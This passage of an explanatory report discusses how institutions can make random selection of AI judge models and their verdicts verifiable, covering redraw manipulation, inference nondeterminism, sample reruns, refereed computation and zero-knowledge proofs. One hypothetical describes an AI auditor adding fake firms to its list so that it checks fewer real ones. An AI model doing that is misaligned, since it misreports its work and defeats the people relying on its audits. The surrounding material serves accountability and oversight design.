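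A small change to the list can change every selection. If the auditor in the example struck model 1 off its list after the draw, it would divide the first hash value by 4 instead of 5, and the formula would pick model 3 instead of model 2. Eastlake's rule is never to change a published list. If the draw picks somebody ineligible, the administrator skips that person and takes the next one drawn. The IETF did this in 2015, when a selected member could not serve. Alvestrand (2015) announced in *Nomcom 2015* that he would rerun the selection with the same seeds and take the eleventh person.

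Late submissions create a similar problem in a dispute. If the institution accepts new evidence after the draw and keeps the same model, the party can tailor the evidence to that model. If it draws again, a party that dislikes the model can use late evidence to get another. It is safest to settle all arguments about what belongs in the file before the draw. The IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025) moved all its sources of randomness to dates after the period for challenging the volunteer list.

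An operator can also cheat by abandoning a draw when it dislikes the result. If it wants one particular model out of five, an honest draw gives it a 20% chance of getting that model. If it can cancel and redraw once, perhaps by blaming a computer failure, the chance rises to 36%, and with two cancellations it rises to 49%. The rules should therefore name a backup source of randomness in case the main one fails, and the institution should publish every draw, including abandoned ones. An operator that contributes a secret number, as in Felten's scheme, can claim to have lost it whenever it dislikes the result. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer could punish an operator that fails to open a commitment and assume the worst about what it contained.

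If a model becomes unavailable between filing and judgment, taking the next model in a fixed order is better than redrawing. But an operator that can invent a reason to withdraw a model still has a 40% chance of getting its favourite, because the favourite only has to be first or second in the order. The institution should confirm that every model works before the draw and explain any later withdrawal publicly.

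An institution that has the model's weights can detect an update because the sealed hash will no longer match. It usually doesn't have the weights of a model that another company hosts. Scale, a company that evaluates AI agents, found that results from identical tests on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic varied by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next. Scale attributes this partly to changes the providers make to their systems. An institution that wants exact reruns therefore needs a model it can store, or a provider that promises to keep the old version running.

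### Getting the same verdict twice

An honest institution will look dishonest if the rerun in step 6 produces a different verdict. Fixing the seed does not always prevent this. *CoRun* (2026) notes that a model can write different text from the same prompt, settings and seed.

The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. If a computer kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, because it would round down twice, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference like this can change which one the model picks and everything it writes afterwards.

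In a September 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation to how busy the server is. Servers process requests from different users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. So a contractor's verdict could depend on how many other people were using the system. *BlockLock* (2026) measured the effect with a small Google model running on two chips. Repeated runs always matched when the server handled one request at a time, but only 21.8% of pairs matched with ordinary batches of eight. All pairs matched again when the researchers fixed the layout of the batch.

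Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), these produced 1,000 identical runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, but cut the amount of text the server could produce by about 61.5%. Estimates of this loss vary widely. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, puts it at about 20% and reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, claims a negligible slowdown for similar routines when its V4 model generates text. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a loss of up to 52% for another widely used system.

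Besides varying the batch size, servers split long prompts into pieces and reuse work from earlier requests, which can also change the output. *Vosti* (2026) presents a system that handles all three and passed all 5,488 exact comparisons across seven models. An arbiter with few cases can more simply run each case alone. This uses the hardware inefficiently, but the extra cost is small compared with an $18,000 dispute.

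A reviewer may also have different hardware from the operator. Cankaya found that standard software usually gives identical results on the same type of chip if the reviewer knows the chip type, the exact weights, how the operator divided the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

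He then wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, so a reviewer does not need the same chips. He tested it on a small model, and it does not yet cover the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use.

A reviewer can check an institution's verdicts by rerunning a random sample of them. If the institution misreports 1% of its verdicts, 300 randomly chosen reruns have a 95% chance of catching at least one misreported verdict, whether it has issued 10,000 verdicts or a million. The reviewer should draw the sample only after the institution has committed to its records.

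Another approach is to have several companies run the same judgment. In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a referee compares their results. If the results differ, the referee finds the first calculation on which the companies disagree and redoes only that one, so a client with a modest computer can find out which company is wrong. The client gets the correct result if at least one company is honest. The method requires different chips to round numbers identically, and enforcing this increased the computing required for a 1-billion-parameter model by about 60%.

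Most of the researchers behind Verde work at Gensyn, which has built a product on it. Gensyn's announcement, *Introducing Judge*, claims that its AI judge gives exactly the same results on different devices, but includes no measurements to support this. It suggests dispute resolution as a future use. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026), from the company Pelloran, makes the same claim about a system that uses only whole numbers, whose sums do not depend on the order in which they are added.

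### Proving a decision without publishing it

Parties to a dispute may not want outsiders to read their files, and an auditor may want to keep some of its methods secret. Kroll and colleagues explain how an institution can still prove that it followed its rules. It publishes separate commitments to its decision policy, the information in the case and the outcome. It then adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the sealed policy, applied to the sealed information, gives the sealed outcome, without revealing anything else. If the institution uses the same policy commitment in every case, outsiders can see that everyone faced the same rules. A court that wants to know more can order the institution to open the commitments.

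Kroll and colleagues apply their method to the annual lottery in which the United States awards 50,000 immigrant visas. Some applicants suspect that officials favour certain people, and winners may face reprisals from people who think the winners secretly helped the US government. Publishing the applicants' names would add to that danger. Nobody can replay the draw, because the software takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system. They propose that the State Department commit to its software and the applications, draw a seed with the help of outside organizations, and publish a zero-knowledge proof of the result.

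Even then, officials could add invented applicants and give any places these won to people they chose. An AI auditor could similarly add fake firms to its list so that it checks fewer real ones. If it had promised to check 200 firms and added 50 fake ones to its list of 1,000, about ten of its checks would fall on the fake firms. It should therefore draw from a list that somebody else maintains, such as a public company register.

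Zero-knowledge proofs are practical for a lottery but not yet for a large language model. Arun and colleagues say producing a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as running the program. For now, an institution could use a zero-knowledge proof for the draw and let the parties or a court-appointed expert check the verdict by rerunning the model. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a similar combination of commitments and proofs for secret surveillance orders, which could warn their targets if published, and reports that the system's components ran efficiently.

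A proof that an institution followed its policy does not show that the policy is fair. Kim (2017) argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, that bias often comes from wider social processes rather than the code, so randomization cannot rule it out. If all five models on a panel favour claimants who write like lawyers, those claimants will have an advantage even if the draw is honest.
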